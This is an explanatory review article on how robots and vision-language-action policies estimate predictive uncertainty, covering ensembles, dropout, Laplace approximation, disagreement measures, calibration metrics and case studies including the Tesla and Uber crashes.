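# Predictive uncertainty and diversity in embodied AI and robot learning

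## What the requirement says and where it comes from

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that acts through a physical body, such as a robot arm, a self-driving car or a planetary rover. In robot learning, a part of this field, engineers train a robot's behaviour from data instead of writing it by hand. The trained part is usually a neural network, which gives an answer even when the input is quite unlike anything in its training data. Many roboticists therefore hold that a robot working outside a controlled setting must estimate how far its predictions may be from the truth, which the field calls predictive uncertainty. They also hold that it must be able to consider, learn from and carry out more than one course of action, which is loosely called diversity.

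*The Role of Predictive Uncertainty and Diversity in Embodied AI* (Senanayake, 2024), a short guide by an Arizona State University roboticist, put the two requirements together. Cambridge University Press published it as a book chapter of the same title in 2025. In one of its examples, a Mars rover builds an elevation map from its sensor readings and plans a route over it, but boulders hide the ground behind them. If the mapping software fills the gap with its single best guess, the map may show flat ground there, and it won't distinguish the guess from ground the rover has measured.

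Suppose instead that the map stores a mean elevation and a variance for each spot, where the variance expresses how widely the true elevation might scatter around the mean. The variance is large behind the boulder. The software can draw any number of complete terrains from this map, some with flat ground behind the boulder, some with a pit two metres deep, and practically none with a pit ten kilometres deep. A planner can then try each route on all of these terrains and pick the route that does least badly if the pit is real, or the one that uses the least power. A mean and a variance are only the simplest description of this kind. If they are read as a bell curve, a pit and a mound of the same size are equally likely, though a geologist might think one is more likely than the other.

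### The argument, step by step

Senanayake starts from the aim that robots should learn efficiently and act robustly in an unrestrained physical world. No training programme can cover the countless situations a robot could meet there, and trying to would be wasteful, since many of them make no difference to what the robot should do. The robot therefore needs a way to tell which possibilities matter, and attaching a likelihood to each one helps. Doing so means representing uncertainty, whether as probabilities, as sets of possible outcomes or in some other form.

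Few people dispute that a robot can face countless situations. *Embodied AI in Action* (2026) reports that panellists at the 2026 SAE World Congress, an engineering conference, agreed that nobody can list in advance every scenario for a vehicle or robot in an open setting. It is less certain that the robot must therefore estimate likelihoods. It might also cope with unfamiliar situations by moving slowly everywhere, or by generalising so well from its training that they seldom cause it to fail. The planner also needs the severity of each outcome as well as its probability, because a deep pit with a 2% chance of being there can matter more to a rover than a shallow dip with a 50% chance.

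Senanayake distinguishes two uses for predictive uncertainty and diversity. In the evaluative use, a model trained on data produces several hypotheses about the world, each with a likelihood, and the robot evaluates its decisions against them. The rover's terrains are an example. In the generative use, engineers produce varied worlds, for example with a physics simulator or a text-to-video model. They train robots in these worlds, sometimes randomizing the simulator's settings (domain randomization), or search the worlds for cases in which an existing robot fails.

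The two uses face quite different limits on computing. The rover's hypotheses about the ground ahead have to be ready while it is driving, and it has to compute them on its onboard computer. Simulated worlds can take weeks to compute in a data centre, because this happens before the robot moves. An objection that one use needs too much computing may therefore not apply to the other.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

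Senanayake lists five sources of uncertainty. Physical limits are the most familiar, since sensors give inaccurate readings and motors miss their targets. A self-driving car that places a pedestrian on a stored map adds the error of its laser rangefinder to the error in its own position, which grows among tall buildings where GPS is poor. Model limits arise because a robot has to respond in real time on modest hardware, so engineers use smaller or compressed networks, which make more mistakes. Partial observability covers whatever the sensors cannot detect, such as the ground behind a boulder, a road in fog or the intentions of a person standing at the kerb. Surroundings also change while the robot works, for example when somebody moves a cup along the table.

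The remaining source is domain shift, which most of the literature calls distribution shift. It is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained or calibrated and those in which it is used. Senanayake's example is a car trained only on data from Arizona that then has to drive in Boston snow or among kangaroos in Australia. Rudner and Toner (2024) use a similar case in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, and add that engineers can manage a shift they foresee fairly easily, for example by collecting data in snow, while the damage comes from shifts that nobody foresaw.

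An older distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty cuts across the five sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data or the world, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. A laser rangefinder pointed at a wall returns a slightly different distance each time, and a thousand more readings would not make the next one any less variable. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. The Arizona car has a lot of epistemic uncertainty about snow, and a winter of driving in Boston would remove much of it.

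For a robot choosing an action, the division has an exact form. Imagine all the networks that would fit the training data about equally well. Write *o* for the robot's observation, *a* for its action, *D* for the training data and *θ* for the weights of one such network. Entropy, written *H*, measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and equals zero when one outcome is certain. In the decomposition that Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, use,

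H[p(a | o, D)] = E_θ H[p(a | o, θ)] + I(a; θ | o, D)

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the spread within each network's prediction, averaged over the networks, which is the aleatoric part. The last term, called mutual information, measures how much the networks' predictions differ from one another, which is the epistemic part.

Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and both are fine. If every network that fits the data gives each side a 50% chance, the total uncertainty is one bit, and all of it is aleatoric because the networks all predict the same two options. If half of the networks give left a 100% chance and the other half give right a 100% chance, the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic, and the robot has reason to be careful. A score that reports only the total cannot distinguish these two cases.

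The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the situation, as *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) also notes. While the rover stays where it is, more photographs will not reveal the pit, so the uncertainty behaves like the aleatoric kind. It disappears once the rover drives round the boulder. Senanayake goes further and calls randomness a "comfort term" for things that people cannot model or do not care to.

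### From maps to motions

The rover's prediction is a map, but in much current work the prediction is the robot's movement itself. A policy is the learned function that turns what a robot observes into what it does next, for example a network that takes a camera image of a table and outputs the next movements of a gripper. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the plate in the sink", and outputs robot motions. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives the usual formal version, in which the input at each moment consists of the images, the robot's joint positions and the instruction, and the output is a "chunk" of several future actions. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, successful or not, in simulation or on a real robot.

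This design gives the operator no way to know when to distrust the output. VLAs often lack a built-in means of introspection, according to *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026), and Römer and colleagues describe policies that confidently make erratic motions in unfamiliar scenes when they should stop or ask for help. Engineers would like a well-calibrated confidence score, meaning that 80% of the rollouts given 80% confidence succeed.

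### Four things called diversity

"Diversity" has at least four meanings in this literature, and authors slide between them.

Diversity can mean a range of hypotheses, like the rover's many terrains. In this sense it is nearly a synonym for uncertainty, and Senanayake uses it this way when he asks for diverse outputs, rather than a single one, to represent the model's uncertainty.

Diversity can refer to actions. A policy may retain several ways of doing the same thing, such as passing an obstacle on either side, or a legged robot may have several gaits to try when a leg breaks. This kind of diversity describes what the robot can do, and the robot may be quite certain about all of these actions.

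Diverse training experience is a separate issue. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) argue that the volume of training data matters less than its coverage of the physical world, including failures and rare or dangerous events. They complain that current collections consist mostly of successful demonstrations by experts. Recording dangerous situations to fill this gap can put people and robots in danger.

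Finally, tests can be diverse. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a good score under restricted conditions does not establish that a robot is fit for wider use. Varied tests don't improve the robot unless someone acts on the results, but they do change what its makers can justifiably claim about it.

A system can easily have one of these properties without the others. A policy trained in a hundred kitchens may have only one way of picking up a cup, and a rover can store a thousand terrains in memory and still have only one safe route. An experiment that supports one kind of diversity therefore doesn't automatically support the others, although papers often cite it as if it did.

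### The safety argument and two crashes

The usual argument for predictive uncertainty has been safety. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017), an influential early statement of this argument, opens with two failures of image recognition. One was the first death involving an assisted-driving system, in May 2016, which Kendall and Gal attributed to the perception system confusing the white side of a trailer with bright sky. The other was an image classifier that labelled two African Americans as gorillas. They wrote that if the algorithms had assigned high uncertainty to these errors, the system "may have been able to make better decisions and likely avoid disaster".

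That wording is hedged, and they offered no analysis of the crash to back it. The car, a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, struck a truck that was turning across its path. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* gives the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield combined with the car driver's inattention, which came from relying too much on the automation. In its full report, the NTSB also found that the car's automation did not detect the crossing truck and "was not designed to" do so. The crash illustrates the worry well enough, but it is poor evidence that uncertainty estimates are the remedy. Such an estimate describes a prediction, and it is far from clear what it would have been for a kind of hazard that the system was never built to recognise, or what the car would have done with it.

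A later crash is more directly relevant to the remedy. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB's reconstruction from the car's data, the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. It then kept changing its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and "other". With each change it discarded the record of her past movement, so it never predicted her path correctly. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had designed it to do this because the company was worried about false alarms and expected the operator to step in. The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds.

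The system produced no formal uncertainty estimate, so the Tempe crash does not test how well one works. But a label that changes several times in three seconds is a sign of uncertainty, and the software had no way to slow the car in response. False alarms were also a real concern, since braking hard at every uncertain detection is dangerous. An uncertainty estimate is useful only with a rule for acting on it, and any such rule has drawbacks.

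Roboticists have still treated the requirement as a priority. In *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics*, Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues (2018) ranked the learning abilities a robot's vision system needs on a scale from 0 to 5. Calibrated uncertainty was level 1, reliable identification of unknown objects was level 2, and the leading object detectors of the time were at level 0. Part of their reasoning was that calibrated probabilities would let a robot treat a neural network like any other sensor and combine its output with other readings by standard methods. Sinha and colleagues make the same demand of today's general-purpose robots, writing that such a robot must "know when it doesn't know".

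### The rival view

The alternative is to make the robot wrong less often. If epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that more data can fix, the money spent on measuring it might be better spent on collecting data. Kendall and Gal concede that the large datasets common in computer vision remove most epistemic uncertainty, but they add that a model must estimate it to detect inputs from outside its training data.

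Recent results give this view some support. *π0.5* (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, trained versions of a VLA on household data from between 3 and 104 locations, then tested them on chores such as making a bed and putting dishes in a sink, in mock homes absent from the training data. Performance improved with the number of locations, and the best model did about as well as a control model trained on the test homes themselves. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) varied the amount of robot data used in pre-training and tested the resulting models on four tasks with unfamiliar rooms and objects. Success rose from 26% with no such data to 75% with all of it. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, two Physical Intelligence researchers, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg, predict that diverse data and larger models will bring robustness. They have a commercial interest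 in being right, but these results do show the trend they point to.

Uncertainty estimates also have problems. Senanayake acknowledges that some methods require a lot of computation and are sometimes inaccurate, which defeats their purpose, and that the problem gets worse as models grow while a robot's hardware does not. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to use ensembles, a standard method that compares several separately trained networks, with the largest models. They also ask what it could mean for an input to lie outside the training data when that data is the internet. Rudner and Toner warn that a model may be well calibrated in the laboratory but lose its calibration when conditions change, leaving its users with false confidence.

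All of this weakens the case for uncertainty estimates but does not refute it. With a success rate of 75%, one attempt in four still fails, and the average can't be used to predict which one. The rival view does not count against diversity in general either. The household result supports diverse training experience, so the two camps agree on that point.

### What would settle it

An uncertainty estimate has to separate rollouts that will fail from rollouts that will succeed, under conditions that differ from training. It is not enough for the estimate to rise when the camera image looks strange. Römer and colleagues point out that modern general-purpose policies often cope with strange images, so unfamiliar input alone does not reliably predict failure. Acting on the estimate also has to prevent more harm than the extra stops and requests for help cause. The fair comparison is with a robot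 whose makers spent the same effort on more data or a better policy. If that robot fails less often and less badly, or if a crude alarm such as a time limit catches the same failures, the requirement loses most of its justification.

A simpler test of whether diverse hypotheses help is to compare a planner given the single best map with one given many sampled maps, on terrain where the hidden parts matter. If both choose the same routes, the extra maps add computation without benefit.

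A robot that has several ways to do a task should recover more often than a robot with one well-practised method when the usual way stops working, because something blocks the path or a joint fails. The case for diverse actions depends on this advantage. If robots with alternatives don't recover more often, or if keeping the alternatives makes them worse at ordinary work, those who want diverse actions need to justify them.

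Variety and quantity tend to grow together in training data, so a convincing experiment holds the number of demonstrations fixed and changes only how many places, objects or situations they come from. If policies trained on demonstrations from one kitchen did as well as policies trained on demonstrations from a hundred, that would be strong evidence against the requirement. Varied tests are worth the expense if they expose failures that standard tests miss and that later occur in real use, or if they change which of two policies a buyer should choose.

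## How a robot estimates its own uncertainty

Suppose a four-legged robot has a network that takes an image of the ground ahead and outputs the probability that a foot placed there will hold. For one patch, it outputs 50%. The training data may have contained thousands of similar patches, half of which gave way, or it may have contained nothing similar, making the 50% arbitrary. The robot has good reason to behave differently in these two cases, but the output is the same in both. For an unfamiliar surface, the network could as easily output 99%, because training adjusts its weights to fit the examples, which hardly constrains its outputs for inputs far from those examples.

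A single network can learn aleatoric uncertainty. If half the gravel patches in the data give way, training pushes the network's predicted probability that gravel will give way towards 50%. Epistemic uncertainty is harder to estimate, and Senanayake writes that doing so involves representing multiple models, as a set, an ensemble or a probability distribution. Networks that fit the same data must give similar answers where data is plentiful but can differ where there is none, so their disagreement indicates how well the data determines the answer.

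### Three ways to get several models

A deep ensemble is the simplest method. Engineers train the same network design several times (say, five) on the same data, each time with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. The robot runs each image through all five networks, then uses the average of their output probabilities as the prediction and the spread as a measure of uncertainty. Training, memory and on-board computation all increase fivefold, which is practical for a small terrain classifier but not for a VLA with billions of weights.

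Monte Carlo dropout gets its models from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on a few of them. Engineers normally disable it after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and pass the same image through the network perhaps twenty times. Each pass uses a different random selection of units, and the result is again a set of probabilities. Engineers train and store only one network, but each prediction takes twenty passes. The spread of the probabilities also depends on the dropout rate, which the engineers choose. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) gave each unit a 20% chance of dropping out when they tested the method on image classifiers in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. A higher rate would generally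 have produced more disagreement from the same data.

The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network, and measures how far its weights could move before the fit to the data gets noticeably worse. Write *θ\** for the trained weights, *L* for the total training loss and *H* for the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Near the trained weights,

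L(θ) ≈ L(θ\*) + ½ (θ − θ\*)ᵀ H (θ − θ\*)

This is the shape of a bell curve centred on *θ\** with covariance *H*⁻¹. Directions in which the loss rises steeply get a small variance, because the data constrains them tightly, and flat directions get a large one. Engineers draw sets of weights from the bell curve and run each set as a separate network. The method requires no retraining, but *H* has 16 trillion entries for a network with 4 million weights, so practical versions keep only part of the matrix or apply the method only to the last layer. The sampled networks also all lie close to a single solution, whereas an ensemble starts training from separate points and can find quite different networks that fit the data equally well.

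### Disagreement as a number

For a finite set of models, the entropy decomposition becomes simple arithmetic. If *N* models give the predictions *p*₁ to *p*_N, and *p̄* is their average, then

disagreement = H(p̄) − (1/N) Σ H(pᵢ)

The first term is the total uncertainty, and the second is the average entropy of the individual models. The table shows the calculation in bits for three models that predict the chance of safe footing.

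| Predictions | Average prediction | Total uncertainty | Average entropy of the models | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The average and the total are the same in the first two rows. In the first row, the models have learned conflicting predictions for this patch, and more data would show which is right. In the second, every model predicts a 50% chance that the footing will hold.

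The last row shows a weakness of the method. If three models all predict 0.9 for a surface that none of them encountered in training, their disagreement is zero, just as it would be if they had encountered it ten thousand times. Five copies of one network would score zero on every input, regardless of what they had failed to learn. The estimate therefore works only if the models are diverse, meaning that they represent a range of hypotheses. Their diversity must also be of a particular kind, because badly trained models disagree about everything, including surfaces the data covers well.

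### When the models agree without knowing

Ensemble members usually share training data and design, so they can share mistakes. If the labellers marked crusted snow as firm ground, every member learns that it is firm, and adding members doesn't correct the mistake.

Ensemble members can also agree when nothing has been mislabelled. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an abstract example that can be adapted to footsteps. Suppose all the training footsteps on a planet were on rock, and the sand there is equally likely to be firm, holding 90% of the time, or soft, holding 10% of the time. A set of models that represented this uncertainty faithfully would split, with half predicting 0.9 for sand and half predicting 0.1, and their disagreement would be 0.53 bits. But every network trained across many such planets to make the best single prediction learns to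 answer 0.5. Young proved that disagreement then shrinks to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same. In an experiment on the abstract version, the disagreement among eight small networks fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 at the end, while the true value remained 0.53 bits.

That result applies to networks trained over many related problems. An ensemble trained once on one fixed dataset can go wrong in a different way. Young shows that for linear models with more weights than data points, the disagreement between ensemble members depends on how widely engineers spread the starting weights. Doubling that spread quadruples the variance of the predictions, even though the models have learned the same amount. Working ensembles of deep networks fall between these idealised cases. Neither result gives the size of the error for a particular robot, but both make it hard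 to treat disagreement as a direct measure of ignorance.

Model size is a further concern, because *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) found that disagreement between ensemble members collapses as image models grow. Kirsch proposes that a large network already behaves like an average over many smaller networks inside it, and averages resemble each other more than their parts do. Breaking large networks up into diverse sub-models restored some of the disagreement, which fits this explanation.

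Christensen and colleagues saw the same trend in classifiers with between 4 million and 41 million weights. In the largest, disagreement made up only about 20% of the total uncertainty. This is partly due to arithmetic. If five models have an average prediction of 98%, their total uncertainty is 0.14 bits. Disagreement has its largest possible share when four of them predict 100% and the fifth predicts 90%, which makes it 0.05 bits, about a third of the total. Most of the measured uncertainty in a small ensemble of confident models must therefore be classed as aleatoric, whatever its real cause. With fifty models, 49 could predict 100% and one 0%, and all of the uncertainty would then be disagreement. In the experiments, the share due to disagreement did rise with the number of models.

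The collapse in disagreement is less damaging than it sounds, because a score can fall on every input and still rank the inputs in a useful order. In the same experiments, the larger classifiers were better at telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones, even as their disagreement shrank. These image classifiers were thousands of times smaller than the biggest models in use, and we don't know how far either finding applies to robot policies.

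### Cheaper signals for large policies

Since few laboratories can train a large VLA five times, most work with these models takes its uncertainty signal from a single one.

The uncertainty signal that takes the least computation comes from VLAs that choose actions the way a language model chooses words. Such a model divides each part of a movement, such as the gripper's sideways motion, into small steps, called tokens, and gives each one a probability. A typical action needs seven tokens, three for position, three for orientation and one for opening the gripper. One uncertainty score is 1 minus the average of the highest probability at each of the seven positions, and entropy also works. These scores rise when the model spreads probability across several options, even if the choice between them is harmless, as when a gripper could pass a mug equally well on either side. They stay low when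 the model is confidently wrong, so they miss those errors.

Other policies begin with random noise and refine it step by step into a movement. Engineers can run such a policy several times on the same image, with fresh noise each time, and measure the spread of the actions. This works without token probabilities but multiplies the computation. It also has the mug problem, because a policy that has properly learned both routes will sample both, which widens the spread. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (Valle, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes this spread as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. That is doubtful, because all the samples come from one set of weights, so in the decomposition their spread belongs to the entropy within a model rather than to disagreement between models.

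A third approach ignores the actions and looks at the network's internal features, the lists of numbers into which it converts an image. Engineers record the features of the training images, compute their mean *μ* and covariance *Σ*, and measure how far a new feature vector *x* lies from them. A common choice, which Senanayake lists among the tools for detecting unfamiliar inputs, is the Mahalanobis distance,

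d = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

A deviation adds more to the distance if the training data rarely varied in that direction. The distance can reveal a strange scene even when the policy is confident, which the other two signals can't do. But it doesn't measure whether the strangeness matters for the task, and the features may be ordinary even when a robot drops a familiar cup in a familiar kitchen. Computing the distance also requires the training data or a stored summary of it, and the makers of large models don't always release either.

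### What the signals tracked in practice

Valle and colleagues tested eight uncertainty measures by comparing them with human judgement. They ran three VLAs (OpenVLA, π0 and SpatialVLA) on four simulated tasks, such as picking up an object or putting one inside another, with two robot arms. Of 6,000 attempts, 908 succeeded. Two engineers rated the quality of each successful attempt as high, medium or low, and a third settled their disagreements. On the picking task, π0 and SpatialVLA had similar numbers of successes (161 and 191), but the engineers rated 51 of π0's as high quality, compared with 132 of SpatialVLA's.

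Four of the measures used token probabilities and one used the spread of repeated samples. The other three measured jerkiness, or how abruptly the commanded action changes from one moment to the next. One took the second difference of successive actions, *a*ₜ − 2*a*ₜ₋₁ + *a*ₜ₋₂, which is zero when the robot moves at a steady speed and grows when it keeps correcting itself.

Valle and colleagues report rank correlations that varied widely, where 1 means that lower uncertainty always went with higher quality. On the picking task, the correlation for the simple token score was 0.44 with OpenVLA, 0.60 with π0 and 0.55 with SpatialVLA. For the second-difference score, it was 0.41, 0.83 and 0.61 with the same models. When π0 had to put one object inside another, the correlations for both scores were close to zero. When it had to put one object on top of another, the correlation for the token score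 was −0.66, so better attempts tended to have more uncertainty. One possible reason is that π0 doesn't pick its final actions token by token, and the probabilities came from an earlier stage of the model.

Two of the jerkiness measures were the most dependable, with moderate to strong correlations with the raters' quality scores in 8 of the 12 combinations of task and model. Some of this agreement was inevitable, because the instructions to the raters defined high quality partly as smooth motion without hesitation. The measures also wrongly gave excellent scores to some robots that never found the object and stood still. Valle and colleagues suggest a minimum-movement check, which would catch these cases.

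Repeated sampling did worst. Six of the twelve combinations gave no usable correlation because the repeated runs produced identical actions, and only one correlation among the rest was statistically significant. It was also slow. With π0, the extra samples added 1.9 seconds to a prediction that took about half a second, compared with 0.07 seconds for the token scores. Valle and colleagues advise against using repeated sampling, but they tested it with only four samples, and two of their three models hardly vary their actions. Their advice may not apply to policies whose actions vary more between samples.

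All of these correlations cover only successful attempts, but a robot most needs to know when it will fail. The measures distinguished good successes from failures fairly well for π0 and SpatialVLA, but they mostly did not distinguish clumsy successes from failures.

### Disagreement between viewpoints

Comparing several answers from one model makes more sense if the inputs differ. *Remember with Confidence* (Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone of MIT, 2026) describes UQ-DAAAM, a system that does this for a robot's memory. As the robot travels, the system builds a three-dimensional map of the objects it passes and stores a written description of each, so that a person can later ask what was where and when. A vision-language model, which turns images into text, writes the descriptions. Earlier systems treated these descriptions as final, so a poor view of an object could leave a wrong description in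 memory with nothing to mark it as doubtful.

UQ-DAAAM picks three views of each object and has the model describe all three separately. A text encoder turns each description into a vector of length 1, such that descriptions with similar meanings point in similar directions. The system then lengthens the vectors of descriptions the model was less sure of, multiplying each by exp(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average probability of its words. The uncertainty score is

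u = log det(ZᵀZ + λI)

where the columns of *Z* are the lengthened vectors and *λ* is a tiny constant for numerical stability. The determinant is the squared volume that the vectors span. For two descriptions the model is completely sure of, it is 1 − *c*², where *c* is the cosine of the angle between them. If they mean the same thing, *c* is near 1 and the score is strongly negative. If they are unrelated, *c* is 0 and so is the score.

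Objects with an uncertainty score above a threshold get up to two more views. The system gives priority to images in which the object is large and central, and a language model then merges all the descriptions, giving more weight to the later ones. In one case, the first three views led to descriptions of the same object as an air vent, a shop sign and a slatted structure. Closer views showed a window with a dark frame, and the score, rescaled for reporting, fell from 0.85 to 0.31.

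Zhang and colleagues evaluated the system on seven outdoor recordings with 98,866 frames and 18,298 objects. It re-examined about a third of the objects, and the extra views brought 92% of the doubtful ones below the threshold. With the same budget, choosing objects with poor-quality views brought 34% below it, and choosing at random brought 6%. The comparison is biased towards the method because it counts only the doubtful objects, which are the ones the method selects. The formula is also biased towards extra views, because if the model assigns full confidence to a new description, any overlap with the earlier ones lowers the score.

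Answers to questions about the recordings are better evidence. Accuracy on descriptive questions rose from 71.1% without re-examination to 76.1%, compared with 71.6% for random extra views and 74.3% for the best rival uncertainty score. The average error in locating objects fell from 41.8 to 37.8 metres, although for the longest stretches of recording it rose from 53.5 to 58.9 metres. The gains are modest, but the comparison was fair because every refinement method had the same number of extra views.

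The benefit also depended on how the system measured disagreement. When it chose objects by a simpler measure of how dispersed their descriptions were, accuracy was 73.7%, slightly below the 74.8% from choosing the objects with the worst views. With the volume score, accuracy was 75.2% when the system left all the vectors at length 1 and 76.1% when it lengthened the doubtful ones. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues compared how well different scores identified questions about single images that a model should decline to answer. A rival score called EigenScore did better on all three datasets in the figures they report, although they write that their own score was the best guide.

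Views can also agree on a wrong answer. From the first views of a bicycle rack, the model described a rectangular box, a rubbish bin and a mailbox. From a clearer view, it described a tall phone booth with a sliding glass door, and the uncertainty went down. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that several views may consistently support the same mistake. Ensembles also have this problem when their members share errors, but it is worse here because every description comes from one model.

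The system processes 13.5 frames a second on a single graphics card, faster than the sensors deliver them. But the extra descriptions aren't available until the system shuts down, so the robot can't use them during the drive.

### The dispute over the two kinds

Several groups doubt that the models' average entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty and that their disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) computed both scores for large collections of photographs and found that they ranked the images in much the same order, even after epistemic uncertainty was deliberately added to the data. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, reviews similar evidence. Average entropy was about as good as disagreement at spotting unfamiliar inputs, and disagreement was about as good as average entropy at predicting where human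 labellers differ, which should reflect aleatoric uncertainty. Christensen and colleagues found that average entropy was often better than disagreement at detecting unfamiliar images.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty moves with the situation, as it did for the rover and its boulder. According to *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025), the distinction has a clear meaning only within a chosen model of the situation. Young makes the sharper objection that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as what more data removes, doesn't always match the usual measure, which is disagreement between faithful models. On the planet with the untested sand, the measure classes the doubt about whether the sand is firm or soft as epistemic. A million more footsteps on rock would not reduce that doubt, though one step on the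 sand would remove most of it. Young proposes splitting epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data reduces and a part that only data from elsewhere reduces. A robotics company could use this distinction to decide whether to keep its fleet on the usual routes or send it somewhere new.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, would drop the two-way split. They argue that researchers use the two terms for too many different quantities, and that disagreement is at best a rough estimate of how much uncertainty would disappear with unlimited data. They define uncertainty instead as the loss a decision-maker expects even after choosing the best available action, so its measure depends on the consequences of mistakes. If the loss is the squared error of a prediction, uncertainty is the variance. For a rover, it might be the expected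 damage on the safest route.

The defence of the split is mostly practical. Bickford Smith and colleagues themselves report that choosing training examples by disagreement produces better models than choosing them by total uncertainty, even when disagreement was the worse estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. They suggest that disagreement tracks how much the next few examples would teach the model, which is what matters when choosing what to label next. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that two standard methods failed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. It treats this as a fault to measure and repair, because people need to respond differently to noise and to ignorance.

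A robot that stopped whenever its total uncertainty was high would stop in front of every obstacle it could pass on either side, so it needs some way to discount harmless alternatives. Disagreement between models is the most direct way available, even if it measures ignorance badly in absolute terms. But the critics' evidence rules out taking the amount of disagreement at face value. Bickford Smith and colleagues warn that a model's own uncertainty is not a reliable indicator of whether to trust it, and that it must be checked against real outcomes.

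## Whether stated confidence matches success

Suppose a robot reports 90% confidence before each of 50 attempts to put a cup in a sink, and 35 of the attempts succeed. Its confidence was too high, but engineers can only discover this by recording the outcomes. Write *C* for the confidence and *Y* for the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Perfect calibration means that the success rate equals the confidence at every level *c*:

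P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c

### Measuring the match

A robot rarely reports exactly the same confidence twice, so researchers group attempts with similar confidence into bins. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and success rate, weighted by the number of attempts in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · | success rate in bin b − average confidence in bin b |

If the same robot makes another 50 attempts at 60% confidence and 30 succeed, the gap is 0.20 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half the attempts, so the ECE is 0.10.

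Of the 100 attempts, 65 succeeded. If the robot had reported 0.65 every time, its ECE would have been zero, but the scores would not have helped its operator tell a good attempt from a bad one. A useful score must also separate attempts that will succeed from those that will fail, a property called discrimination. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

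Two other measures respond to both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better for each:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) = −(1/N) Σ [ yᵢ ln cᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − cᵢ) ]

The Brier score and negative log-likelihood (NLL) differ most on confident failures. A failure at 99% confidence adds 0.98 to the Brier sum and 4.6 to the NLL sum, and the NLL penalty grows without limit as the confidence approaches 100%. Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Expected calibration error (ECE) is not a proper scoring rule, and a forecaster who reports the same confidence every time can get a perfect score.

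| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for half the attempts, 0.6 for the rest | 0.10 | 0.2450 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 0.65 for all | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 for the first half, 0.6 for the rest | 0 | 0.2250 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The constant answer has a better Brier score than the original one, even though it contains no information about individual attempts. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, use a standard split that explains why. If *η* is the success rate among attempts with confidence *C*, then

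Brier score = E[(C − η)²] + E[η(1 − η)]

The first term is the calibration error. The second is smaller when attempts with the same score have more similar outcomes. The terms are 0.020 and 0.225 for the original scores, and 0 and 0.2275 for the constant. The original scores discriminate slightly better than the constant, but their calibration error outweighs this advantage. The scores in the last row of the table discriminate as well as the original scores and have no calibration error.

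Constant predictions also achieve low ECE on real benchmarks. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of predicting whether π0.5 would complete simulated tasks. A baseline that always reported the success rate from earlier attempts had the lowest ECE, 0.017, but an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The paper's own method, which checks how closely the policy's internal features resemble those from successful demonstrations, had a worse ECE, 0.062, but an AUROC of 0.876. Choosing by ECE alone would therefore favor the baseline, even though it can't distinguish failures from successes.

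### What a VLA's own probabilities are worth

*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) was the first broad test of calibration in VLAs. It covered four models that choose actions as tokens: OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA. The confidence score was the average probability of the tokens the model selected, taken before the robot first moved.

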